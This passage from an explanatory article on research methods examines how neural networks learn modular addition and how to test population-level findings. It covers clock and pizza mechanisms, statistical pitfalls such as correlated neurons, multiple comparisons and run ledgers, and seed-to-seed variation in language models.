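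They also estimated how many frequencies this takes. For modulus n, about ln n randomly chosen frequencies give a 50% chance that the correct answer clearly outscores every wrong one. That is 4.1 for modulus 59 and 4.7 for modulus 113, close to the numbers found in trained networks. The derivation relies on an approximation that they acknowledge is poor for some inputs, so the estimate is better treated as a rough guide than as an exact bound. In experiments with MLPs at moduli from 3 to 4,999, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

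The evidence comes from several populations:

| Question | Networks |
|---|---|
| Does a single wave describe each neuron better in wider networks? | 500 for each of three architectures at each of four widths, modulo 59 |
| Does the description hold under other training settings? | 10 seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, with one to four layers |
| Do networks prefer exact cosets when the modulus has factors? | 5,000 in total, modulo 66, with one or four hidden layers |

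The width experiment kept only networks with essentially perfect accuracy, so its results apply to successful networks. In the second experiment, the team replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves. A combination of settings passed only if every network that had reached 100% accuracy stayed there after the replacement, and a large share of combinations passed. Because the experiment covered ten learning rates and a wide range of decay values, it provides much better evidence than a test of a single configuration, although later layers of the transformers needed a more complicated wave.

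The shared algorithm is nevertheless a broad category. The paper proves that any neuron computing a wave responds to an approximate coset, so the substantive finding is that neurons compute waves at a small number of frequencies. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings are an exception, since they learn about n/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues also accept that clocks and pizzas can be very different implementations of the same algorithm.

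In their appendix, they suggest an explanation for the non-circular networks that Zhong and colleagues could not account for. When two principal components belong to different frequencies, plotting one against the other gives a looping curve, even if each frequency has its own circle elsewhere in the embeddings.

### Discs and tori

The December paper, by mostly the same team, makes the stronger claim that the clock and the pizza match in their geometry as well as in their abstract algorithm.

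The argument starts from *simple neurons*. Before the activation function, a simple neuron with frequency f computes

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + ψ)

where A = 2πfa/n and B = 2πfb/n are the angles of the two inputs, and φ and ψ are the neuron's *phases*, which determine where each wave peaks. If the two phases are equal, the angle-addition identity turns this into

(cos A + cos B) × cos φ − (sin A + sin B) × sin φ

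The inputs now appear only through cos A + cos B and sin A + sin B. Every neuron in this frequency's group combines the same two numbers with its own weights, so the group's joint activity lies on a flat disc. These numbers are the coordinates of the sum of the two embedding points, which is twice the midpoint that the pizza algorithm uses.

If the phases vary independently, the group requires all four coordinates cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B, which form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) with one circle for each input. Adding the coordinates in pairs turns the torus into the disc. Neither shape is the clock's circle at the angle A + B, because that circle requires multiplying sines and cosines. If the neurons are simple, the theorem therefore excludes Zhong and colleagues' version of the clock, in which attention multiplies them before these neurons receive their inputs.

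In practice, the disc and the torus are two ends of a scale. If the phase differences are equally often positive and negative, the share of the variance outside the disc is the average of sin²((φ − ψ)/2). Phase differences of about 11 degrees put 1% of the variance outside the disc, and independent phases put half of it outside.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied this analysis to the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. At the one frequency they examined in each network, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance, as expected for a disc. In a network that concatenates the two embeddings, which they call MLP-Concat, four components explained about 25% each, as expected for a torus. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that concatenating the embeddings instead of adding them gave very different results, but had not identified the shape.

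### Comparing neurons across hundreds of networks

The released networks are only two examples, so the team also trained a population. They compared MLP-Concat with MLP-Add, which adds the embeddings, and with transformers that had constant or ordinary attention. The main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, while the appendix twice gives 703 of each architecture, or 2,812 in total. The appendix is more likely to be right, because 703 networks cannot be split equally into four groups.

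For each neuron, they recorded the input pair (a, b) that activated it most strongly, after relabelling the inputs so that every neuron had frequency 1. A simple neuron with equal phases peaks on the diagonal a = b, while a peak at (10, 25) is 15 steps away from it. The *phase alignment distribution* is the distribution of these peaks over all neurons and networks of one architecture. They also repeated the analysis with each neuron's centre of activity in place of its peak.

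They compared the distributions with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It uses a similarity score between points, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance:

MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between groups

If the average similarity is 0.80 within each group and 0.75 between them, MMD² is 0.10 and MMD is 0.32. MMD is zero when the two distributions are identical. The table shows the paper's results for the peaks, their distance from the diagonal, and the two measures that Zhong and colleagues designed.

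| Architectures compared | Peaks | Distance from diagonal | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.211 | 0.773 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.303 | 0.774 | 1.276 |
| MLP-Add and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.389 | 0.727 | 0.984 |
| MLP-Concat and constant attention | 0.199 | 0.632 | 1.244 | 1.380 |
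| MLP-Concat and ordinary attention | 0.172 | 0.570 | 1.109 | 1.256 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 | 0.951 | 1.250 | 1.383 |

Of the six pairs, the two transformers are the most similar on every measure. The paper describes them as very close under all metrics, but its table labels their difference in gradient symmetricity "extremely strong".

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of MLP-Add. The main text describes both transformers as nearly the same as MLP-Add and reports the vector-addition disc in all three, but the appendix states, based on the last two columns, that the transformers are far from vector addition.

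MMD is hard to interpret partly because it has no natural unit. For the neuron comparisons, the team set the similarity scale for each pair to the median distance between points. If they did the same for the network scores, two tight groups at 0.97 and 0.99 could have as large an MMD as two wide groups at 0.1 and 0.9. The raw scores, whose overlap is described in the last section, are therefore easier to interpret. Gradient symmetricity separates the two transformers better than distance irrelevance does.

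### Counting holes

For networks with one to three layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared shapes using *Betti numbers*, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed spaces in a shape. A disc has one piece, no loops and no enclosed spaces, so its Betti numbers are (1, 0, 0). A circle has (1, 1, 0) and a torus has (1, 2, 1). They estimated these numbers for 100 seeds of each model from the 3,481 points that represent all the input pairs.

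In the first layer, MLP-Add and both transformers mostly had discs, while MLP-Concat had a torus. From the second layer on, MLP-Add and the transformers had discs or circles, and MLP-Concat had circles. The two transformers were almost identical, except that discs persisted less often in the later layers of the one with ordinary attention.

Using 100 seeds is a strength, but Betti numbers are a coarse measure of sameness. A disc, a solid ball and a single point all have Betti numbers (1, 0, 0). The method can also miss small holes. The program reported some discs in the networks' output scores, but every one the team checked by hand was a ring with a hole too small for the program to detect. Matching Betti numbers are therefore stronger evidence against a large difference in shape than for two computations being the same.

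### Neurons from one network are not independent

A set of 703 networks with 1,024 neurons each contains about 720,000 neurons. But neurons in the same network are not independent pieces of evidence, because they share a seed, a data split and a small set of frequencies. If one network has unusually well-aligned phases, the alignment will appear in many of its neurons.

The *within-network correlation*, r, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between networks. With m neurons in each network, the effective number of independent neurons is

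total neurons / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 1,023 × 0.05 = 52.15, and 720,000 neurons carry as much information as about 13,800 independent ones. The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Within-network correlation | Effective number of neurons |
|---|---|
| 0 | 720,000 |
| 0.01 | 64,000 |
| 0.05 | 13,800 |
| 0.2 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 703 |

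Widening the networks barely increases the effective number of neurons, and adding more networks would increase it much more. Part of the paper's appendix gives the width as 512 instead of 1,024, which would halve the number of neurons but reduce the effective number only from 13,800 to 13,600.

Even a correlation of 0.05 between neurons in the same network can easily produce a false finding. Suppose 70% of neurons peak on the diagonal on average, and the share varies between networks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05. A researcher compares two groups of ten networks, each with 1,000 neurons. Treating the neurons as independent gives a standard error of 0.65 points for the difference between the groups, but the correct figure is 4.5 points. An ordinary chance difference of 4.5 points would therefore be mistaken for a difference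 of seven standard errors, which would look like overwhelming evidence.

The correlation r also depends on what is measured. Yip and colleagues found that neurons' directions tend to spread evenly around the circle. If a measurement depends on direction, differences between neurons in the same network could cancel out, making their average more precise than an average over the same number of independent neurons. Researchers should therefore estimate r for each measurement instead of reusing a value from another.

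### Which unit the tests used

For the peaks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues sampled 20,000 points from each architecture's pooled distribution of neurons and ran a *permutation test*, which repeatedly shuffles the architecture labels and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. The test used individual neurons as its units, without accounting for which network each came from.

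Twenty thousand points from 703 networks is about 28 per network. With r at 0.05, they carry as much information as about 8,300 independent points. This probably doesn't affect the comparisons with MLP-Concat, where the gaps are large. It could matter for the two transformers' centres of activity, where the MMD was 0.021 and the p-value 0.008. A correct test might not find that difference significant. That result would fit the team's argument that the transformers are alike, but would not prove it.

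The comparison of distances from the diagonal used only 2,000 points per architecture, or about three per network, so the correlation matters much less there. The tests of distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity used one point per network, which is the right unit of analysis. Those tests also found the larger differences between the transformers.

The simplest correction is to resample whole networks. To get a confidence interval for the difference in average distance from the diagonal, the researcher draws 703 networks at random from each architecture, allowing repeats, keeps all the neurons of each network drawn, and recalculates the difference. The researcher repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. A permutation test can likewise keep each network's neurons together when it shuffles the labels. If the two groups share seeds,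 the test should swap labels only within each pair of networks with the same seed.

### A small p-value is not a large difference

In the paper's tables, the p-value for the two transformers' peaks is 0.0000, with an MMD of 0.034. The p-value for MLP-Add and MLP-Concat is also 0.0000, with an MMD of 0.289. (A permutation test cannot establish a probability of exactly zero. With 50,000 shuffles, it can only show that the p-value is below about 0.00002.)

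A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the two populations were identical. It falls as the sample grows, even if the difference stays the same. Suppose 70% of sampled neurons peak on the diagonal in one architecture and 71% in another. The p-value is about 0.03 with 20,000 independent neurons in each group, and below one in a hundred billion with 200,000.

To judge whether a difference is large, researchers need something to compare it with. They could split the networks of one architecture into two random halves and calculate the MMD between them, which shows how large a difference can arise by chance. They could also train the same architecture at two learning rates. If changing the learning rate alters the distribution more than switching from constant to ordinary attention does, it would be hard to call the attention effect large.

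### What the two sides disagree about

Some of the disagreement could come from the training settings. Each architecture in the December paper had one learning rate and one weight decay, and these differed between the transformers as well as from those of Zhong and colleagues:

| | Zhong and colleagues | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, constant attention | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, ordinary attention |
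|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdamW | Adam | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.00075 |
| Weight decay | 2 | 0.000001 (L2) | 0.000025 (L2) |
| Share of data for training | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Pairs used at each step | All training pairs | 59 | 59 |
| Middle-layer neurons | 512 by default | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The transformers might therefore be similar only at these settings. Zhong and colleagues saw a pizza-like pattern fade as a network with ordinary attention trained, and the newer networks may have stopped at an earlier stage of that change. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the released clock was trained with the original settings and its neurons also formed a disc, although that result covers only one frequency in one network.

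Studies also disagree because they define mechanisms differently. Zhong and colleagues identify a pizza by how its scores depend on a − b, and explicitly prefer this pattern to the details of the circuit. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use the shape formed by the inputs to the first layer of neurons. A network can be a clock by the first definition even though those inputs form a disc. This can happen when an extra signal makes the scores look like a clock's while the main component works as a pizza, as in Yip and colleagues' network.

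Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count the disc and the torus as one class of shapes, because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. This rule does exclude some shapes, such as the clock's circle. But the projection loses information, because all pairs of opposite points on the circle map to the centre of the disc, while they have separate positions on the torus. Anyone trying to predict which sums will be difficult for a network therefore has good reason to treat the two shapes as different.

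Evidence could still settle whether ordinary attention multiplies the inputs. The December paper claims that the clock circuit does not occur naturally in practice, but its appendix reports that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain a term in the sum a + b, and it describes attention as a weak source of multiplication. The results therefore support the more limited conclusion that the first layer mostly receives a disc under both kinds of attention.

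No direct reply seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes Nanda and colleagues' transformer as using the clock algorithm. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) treats circular embeddings as a robust finding across studies of modular addition, which is true on either account.

An intervention would be more informative than another comparison of shapes. For each network with ordinary attention, a researcher could replace the attention weights with their averages over all inputs, so that attention can still add the embeddings but no longer multiply them. If the network depends on multiplication, its accuracy should fall sharply. If it mostly uses the disc, most answers should stay correct, with errors concentrated among pairs that are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Running the test on a hundred seeds, at the weight decays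 from both papers, would show whether the result depends on the training settings.

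## Testing and reporting a population finding

Researchers usually invent a measure after looking at some trained networks. They pick a quantity that shows a clear pattern, then adjust details such as the smoothing and the cut-off to make the pattern clearer. Part of that pattern is due to chance, so the measure will usually look better on those networks than on others from the same population.

Suppose a researcher records 20 quantities that are unrelated to each other in 15 networks and checks whether each one predicts the time to grok. Even if none of them does, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one correlation will be significant at the 5% level. With 15 networks, a significant correlation must be at least about 0.51, which would look convincing in a plot. If the researcher then picks one significant quantity and tests only that one on 15 fresh seeds, the chance of another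 significant result falls to 5%.

Researchers have to test a pattern on different networks from the ones in which they first saw it. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in a memory that an AI agent writes for itself, drew its hypothesis from seeds 0 to 8 and tested it only on seeds 9 to 52, although this meant dropping 315 finished runs. Researchers can also train the new networks early and set them aside without evaluating them. Li and Sreedhar (2026) did this in *Natural Ungrokking*, reserving three extra seeds of a small language model in each configuration for a later replication.

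### Fifteen old seeds and fifteen new ones

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Shlok Mehendale and Paras Chopra asked whether networks grok because their weight matrices become simpler. They measured simplicity by *effective rank*. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Dividing each singular value by their total gives shares s₁, s₂ and so on, and the effective rank is

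e^(−(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …))

Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.38.

The main networks were one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97 for 25,000 steps with weight decay 1. The timing measure is the step at which the effective rank of the middle layer's input weight matrix falls fastest. Mehendale and Chopra smoothed the effective-rank curve over five checks and ignored everything before step 4,000, because weight decay lowers the effective rank early on even in networks that never grok. They settled these details on seeds 0 to 14 before training seeds 15 to 29.

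On the old seeds, the steepest fall came 964 steps after grokking on average. On the new seeds it came 850 steps after, with a 95% confidence interval of 560 to 1,140. The paper lists this as hypothesis H1, along with four others tested on MLPs that learned two new tasks, multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113. In the table, "directions needed" means how many of a matrix's strongest directions are enough to keep 99% of held-out accuracy. Where a cell has two values, the first is for multiplication.

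| Hypothesis | Networks | Average difference | Seeds that agreed | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: effective rank falls fastest after grokking | Transformer, new seeds | 850 steps | 14 of 15 | 0.00001 |
| H2: effective rank starts to fall after grokking | MLP, new tasks | 6,300 and 6,700 steps | 15 and 15 of 15 | Both below 0.0001 |
| H3: effective rank falls fastest after grokking | MLP, new tasks | 9,800 and 11,867 steps | 15 and 15 of 15 | Both below 0.0001 |
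| H4: directions needed fall after grokking | MLP, new tasks | 32.9 and 10.8 directions | 15 and 12 of 15 | Below 0.0001, and 0.013 |
| H5: directions needed rise again by the end | MLP, new tasks | 25.1 and 16.9 directions | 15 and 15 of 15 | Both below 0.0001 |

A sixth prediction, about how limiting a matrix's rank changes the time to grok, also held, but the experiment used only three seeds per version and no significance test.

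The weak result for H4 on addition probably comes from the spacing of the saved checkpoints. These networks grokked at about step 15,600 on average, but for 12 of the 15, the first checkpoint after grokking was at step 20,000, when most of the fall in the number of directions may already have happened. For the other three, that checkpoint was at step 15,000, and their counts fell by 40 to 48 directions, compared with an average of about three for the 12.

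H1 alone does not show that the fall in effective rank follows grokking rather than memorisation. Every transformer had memorised its training pairs by step 250, and the measure excludes everything before step 4,000, so any fall it detected had to come after memorisation. Better evidence is that the fall comes later in networks that grok later. Mehendale and Chopra report a correlation of 0.99 between the two times across old and new seeds combined. Their table of individual results also gives 0.99 for the 15 new seeds alone, so the relationship does not depend on the seeds that shaped the measure.

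The tests included only runs that ended with at least 95% held-out accuracy. This rule had removed one of the 15 old seeds, but it removed none of the new seeds or the 30 MLPs used for H2 to H5.

### What fresh seeds do not test

Fresh seeds test only whether a pattern holds for other runs with the same settings. H2 defines the start of the fall as the point where effective rank drops 1% below its maximum. When Mehendale and Chopra raised the MLP's weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1, the whole drop after grokking averaged only 0.5%. Most of those networks would have no starting point to measure, and extra seeds at a weight decay of 0.01 could not have revealed this.

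Results also depend on architecture. Effective rank started to fall about 6,400 steps after grokking in the MLP, but about 1,900 steps before grokking in the transformer, while held-out accuracy was already rising. The MLP tests also covered new tasks but reused seed numbers 0 to 14, and the transformer's timing was never tested on a new task.

A result from a flawed measure can also replicate perfectly. Mehendale and Chopra point out that the narrowing in H4 and H5, where the MLP's solution seems to use fewer directions and then more again, comes from the measure and not from the function the network computes. As the margin between the correct answer and the best wrong one grew more than fourfold, more directions could be deleted before any answer changed. They therefore also counted the directions needed to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values. In the original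 MLPs, that count was about 122 of 128 both before grokking and at step 20,000.

*An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* describes a programming error with the same consequence. The code was meant to put the neurons of 16 networks in matching order so that their weights could be compared. It reordered the weights but not the biases (constants added to each neuron's input), so the reordered network computed a different function. The code had passed a check that scrambled a network and then restored it, because both steps contained the same error. Training more networks would not have exposed the error, but comparing a network's outputs before and after reordering would have.

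### Holding out whole levels of a setting

A researcher who makes a claim across settings needs to test it on settings that were not used to form it. The earlier design had three learning rates, five weight decays and 20 seeds per configuration, for a total of 300 runs. If the researcher fits a formula for the time to grok and holds out 60 of those runs at random, about 16 seeds from every configuration remain in the fitting data. The test then shows only whether the formula can predict other seeds in configurations it was fitted on.

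Holding out all 60 runs with a decay of 4 is a harder test, because the formula has to predict results for a decay that wasn't used to fit it. The researcher can repeat this for each of the five decays, but should report the errors for the highest and lowest separately, since predicting those requires extrapolation rather than interpolation.

Pooling results across settings can hide a predictor's failure to explain more than the settings themselves do. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports a strong pooled correlation for its predicted onset, but adding that prediction to a statistical model that already included the modulus and weight decay did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.50).

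*Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026) held out network size, testing three patterns from networks with about 12,000 weights on networks with up to 50 million. It used criteria registered in advance. Two patterns held. The third, a grok rate that rises and then falls as weight decay increases, changed shape, with a stronger rise and a peak that extended to higher weight decays.

### Repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices

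Even a test on fresh seeds uses one success threshold, one step budget and one filter. A *multiverse analysis* repeats the calculation for every combination of reasonable choices. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) defines a reasonable choice as one with firm theoretical and statistical support. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) argues that a multiverse analysis is still needed when the original analysis was registered in advance, because that analysis uses only one combination of choices.

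Three success thresholds, three training budgets, three circularity filters and three cut-offs between clock and pizza make 81 combinations. None of them requires new training if every run used a constant learning rate and the researcher saved its weights at each budget. A study that only recounts its successes at several accuracy thresholds varies just one of these four choices.

Some choices change the question and belong in separate analyses. For example, the share of networks that ever reach 95% accuracy is a different quantity from the share that end there. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) separates its results because its two kinds of regression estimate different quantities.

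Here is an invented result. It shows how much more common the pizza is in wide networks than in narrow ones, in percentage points:

| Circularity filter | Budget of 20,000 steps | 40,000 steps | 80,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +14 | +7 | +1 |
| At least 99% | +16 | +8 | +2 |
| At least 99.5% | +15 | +6 | +1 |

All nine combinations use the same networks, so the fact that the result holds in six of them doesn't show that it is probably true. Adding budgets of 10,000 and 15,000 steps would probably raise the count without adding any networks. The combinations do show that the filter hardly matters and the budget matters a lot. Width seems to affect which networks finish early, so the claim should be about networks that generalise within 20,000 steps. If the result had depended on a choice that nobody can justify, such as whether the cut-off is 0.5 or 0.6, the question would remain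 open.

Mehendale and Chopra looked for a warning sign of grokking that does not use held-out accuracy. They tried 63 combinations of quantity, baseline period and alarm threshold on the MLP, and only one gave an early warning in all 15 seeds and no false alarms in five networks trained on random labels. That combination used the size of the gradient, with a baseline of 5,000 steps. With a baseline of 2,500 steps, the same quantity raised a false alarm in all five random-label networks, and with 10,000 steps it gave an early warning in only three of the 15 seeds. Mehendale and Chopra rightly call the finding exploratory, since it depends on one combination out of 63.

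Comparing the timing of two curves requires the same threshold for both. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) measures how long before grokking an internal change occurs in 12 networks, and notes that an easier threshold for the internal change can create a false lead. The lead is not an artefact of one threshold, since its median was 330 steps at 70%, 360 at 80% and 390 at 90%, where two runs were censored.

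The list of choices also needs a date. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) notes that analysts may see the results, revise which choices they consider reasonable, and rerun everything.

### Many comparisons across a grid

Researchers who train networks across a grid of settings may be tempted to compare every configuration with every other. If 100 comparisons involve no real difference, testing each at the 5% level gives five false positives on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.4%.

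The 15 configurations in the earlier design make 105 pairs. Each configuration appears in 14 of them, so the pairs are not independent, and one unusually lucky set of seeds can produce a cluster of false positives.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. For the nine tests behind H1 to H5, the limit is 0.05/9 = 0.0056, and H4 on addition no longer passes. The correction is simple, but it makes differences hard to detect in a large grid. Suppose each configuration is trained with 20 separate seeds, and one succeeds on 10 while another succeeds on 17. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.04. After correcting for 105 pairs of configurations, the limit is 0.0005, and the second configuration would have to succeed on all 20 seeds for the difference to pass.

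It is usually better to ask fewer questions. A single trend test across all 300 runs can check whether the grok rate rises with weight decay. The researcher can name that test in advance and present the 105 pairs as a guide for choosing later experiments.

Readers can judge how many comparisons a study made only if it reports the failures. Li and Sreedhar studied how a language model learns a grammatical rule and then loses it during the same training run. They recorded 42 predictions in version control before reading the data, and they list them all. Of these, 22 passed, 12 failed, and eight could not be scored because a measurement or intervention failed its own validity check.

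### A ledger for every run

A *run ledger* accounts for every network the researcher started. Here is one with invented numbers:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| **Launched** | **500** |
| Crashed because of a machine fault | 10 |
| Diverged | 30 |
| Never fitted the training data | 40 |
| Fitted the training data but did not generalise within the budget | 120 |
| Generalised | 300 |
| **Of the 300 that generalised:** | |
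| Excluded by the circularity filter | 60 |
| Passed the filter but unclear | 40 |
| Classified as clock | 140 |
| Classified as pizza | 60 |

Every run belongs on exactly one line at each level, so the counts add up. Some studies, such as the one by Pracher and colleagues, need another line for networks that fitted the training data and later lost the fit.

The same 60 pizzas give three different shares:

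| Denominator | Pizza share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 classified networks | 30% | How common is the pizza among networks with a clear label? |
| 300 networks that generalised | 20% | What share of successful networks did the study identify as pizzas? |
| 500 launched runs | 12% | How often does starting a run lead to an identified pizza? |

The 95% Wilson interval for 60 of 200 is 24% to 37%, so the choice of denominator matters more here than the number of seeds. The true share among successful networks is also uncertain because 100 of them have no label. It is 20% if none of those is a pizza and 53% if all of them are, assuming the 200 labels are correct.

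A study that compares configurations needs to record exclusions separately for each one, because they may be uneven. *Making Uncertainty Visible* found this problem when it repeated a study that used language models to classify texts linked to political parties. One model failed to classify more than half of the texts, and the failures were spread unevenly across the parties being compared.

### What a stranger needs to recompute the result

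Publishing the code and the seeds is not enough. As the thread test in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* showed, rounding can change which seeds grok, so someone who retrains the networks elsewhere may get a different set of successes. Recomputing the published numbers requires the saved results:

- A table with one row for every launched run, including its configuration, seeds, hardware, software version and line in the ledger.
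- The training pairs for each data split.
- Accuracy, loss and average margin at every check, for training and held-out pairs.
- The final weights, and checkpoints from before, during and after generalisation.
- The score from each automatic measure for each network, and any labels assigned by hand.
- The code for training, measuring, filtering and testing.
- A dated record of the predictions and of every later change.

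The final weights of small networks take little space to store. A transformer with 227,313 weights, the size used in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, needs about 0.9 megabytes, so 300 such networks fit in under 300 megabytes.

That study is also missing some records. Its plan called for checkpoints every 500 epochs, but the code never saved them, and it saved the two main checkpoints 499 and 999 epochs late. The planned comparison now requires retraining the networks. For one analysis of groups of networks, the study saved only average losses, so readers cannot calculate how much the individual networks varied.

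The dated record worked better. The authors registered their plan on the evening of 22 August 2026 and had their results by 3 a.m. Four hours later, they added a new criterion because the original one was inconclusive. The version history shows this order, and the paper labels everything based on the new criterion as exploratory.

A paper should also report how many seeds each experiment used and how they were chosen. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) states which experiments used one, two, three or seven seeds. It also states that its authors fixed each set before the experiment and never picked seeds from a larger pool afterwards. Without such a statement, a reader cannot tell whether three reported seeds were planned or were the best three of ten.

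## Populations of larger models

Language model researchers can rarely train another hundred networks to settle a question. They usually train a handful of seeds in one configuration, so they learn little about other learning rates or schedules. Some compare public models instead of training their own, so their population depends on what other people chose to build and release.

### Repeating the training of language models

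Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict words in a very large collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers adapt it to a particular task. Fine-tuning is much shorter, so repeating it takes far less computation than repeating pre-training. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, many times on the same task. The resulting models did about equally well on the standard test but generalised very differently to sentences unlike those in training.

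Those models all began with the same pre-trained weights, so they could not show how much pre-training runs differ. In 2022, Sellam and colleagues released MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT models that they had pre-trained with different seeds.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pre-trained 45 new text-generating models in the Pythia family, which Trott also studied. With the five original runs, there are ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They stopped at 410 million because of the cost. Every run used the same settings, code and documents, lasted 143,000 steps and saved 154 checkpoints. A new seed changed both the initial weights and the way the software shuffled and packed the documents, so the study cannot separate their effects.

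At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, apart from two runs, but the individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.5 for most of training. With four options and evenly spread answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same option 62.5% of the time. Every comparison involved seed 0, so if that seed was unusual, all the scores are too low to represent agreement between seeds in general.

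An average over many questions can hide this sort of disagreement. Suppose two models each have a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are unrelated. On 1,000 questions, their scores would typically differ by only about two percentage points, but one model would be right and the other wrong on about 48% of the questions.

The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size. Their training loss had sudden spikes, and their accuracy dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier if its score on a test was more than two standard deviations from the mean. This rule works poorly with ten seeds, because bad runs also increase the standard deviation. If eight runs score 50% and two score 30%, the mean is 46% and the standard deviation is 8 points. The two bad runs are then exactly two standard deviations below the mean, so the rule misses them,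 and it would still miss them if both had scored zero. The loss spikes are better evidence, since no other run had them.

### Abilities that appear only in some seeds

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. One possible reason, apart from the choice of metric discussed earlier, is that researchers usually plot one model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that each run either learns the ability or doesn't, and that the chance of learning it rises gradually with size.

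Here is an invented example in which a model scores 90% if it has learned the ability and 5% if it hasn't:

| Model size | Runs that learn the ability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 13.5% |
| Small | 30% | 30.5% |
| Medium | 50% | 47.5% |
| Large | 70% | 64.5% |
| Largest | 90% | 81.5% |

The average score rises steadily with model size. But a plot with one run per size would show a single jump from 5% to 90% about 57% of the time, and the jump could come at any size after the smallest. About 41% of the time, the score would fall at least once as the models got larger. Someone with only one of these plots could easily attribute a jump to a critical model size when it came from a lucky seed.

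Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on several tasks, including these three:

| Task | Seeds | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | 200 per size | Width or depth | Two clusters of scores at many sizes |
| Turning statements into questions | 80 per setting | Depth or training text | With six layers, most networks near 100% and some near 0% |
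| Answering multiple-choice questions | 80 per setting | Model size or training text | In one setting, a cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above |

On the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the share of runs with accuracy above 20% mostly rose gradually. The runs still fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the worst error in each answer, so the success threshold did not create the clusters.

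The addition results do include one real threshold, the size at which success becomes possible. Successful runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers in one set of experiments and at two attention heads per layer in the other. Most seeds still failed at these sizes, so an experiment with one run per size would often place the threshold too high.

The training examples in the question task fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one based on word order. Only the test sentences distinguished them, and a network that followed the word-order rule scored near zero. With 90% of the training text chosen to favour the grammatical rule, three-layer networks scored around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer networks were individually more consistent but differed more from each other, as most followed the grammatical rule every time and some followed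 the word-order rule instead.

The multiple-choice experiment used Qwen2.5, a family of public language models. To avoid pre-training 80 models, Zhao and colleagues took one pre-trained model, reset the weights of its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained the whole model further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of this text, some copies of the half-billion-weight model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The ability that appeared in some seeds was therefore mainly the ability to give a valid answer.

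This method produces many runs of a larger model with little compute, but all 80 copies share the same earlier layers. The results therefore describe retraining this particular model, and separately pre-trained models might split differently. The comparison between sizes is also confounded by training length. Copies of the 1.5-billion-weight model reliably reached at least about 25% with the same mixture, but they trained for five passes through the data, while the smaller ones trained for two.

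The outcome measure also affects how much the seed seems to matter. Across 80 seeds, the language models' training loss formed one smooth cluster, but their loss on the multiple-choice questions did not. Researchers who recorded only training loss would have concluded that the runs were nearly interchangeable.

### The same ability at different times

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear during training, using ten Pythia models at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, and a model counted as having the ability if its most likely next word was correct at the last checkpoint. All ten models succeeded at 160 million and 410 million weights. At smaller sizes, some models never did, and those that did learned the task at very different times.

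Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences to the initial weights. But the sizes, seeds and checkpoints match those of PolyPythias, where the seed also changes the order of the training text. If these are the same runs, that order could explain some or all of the differences.

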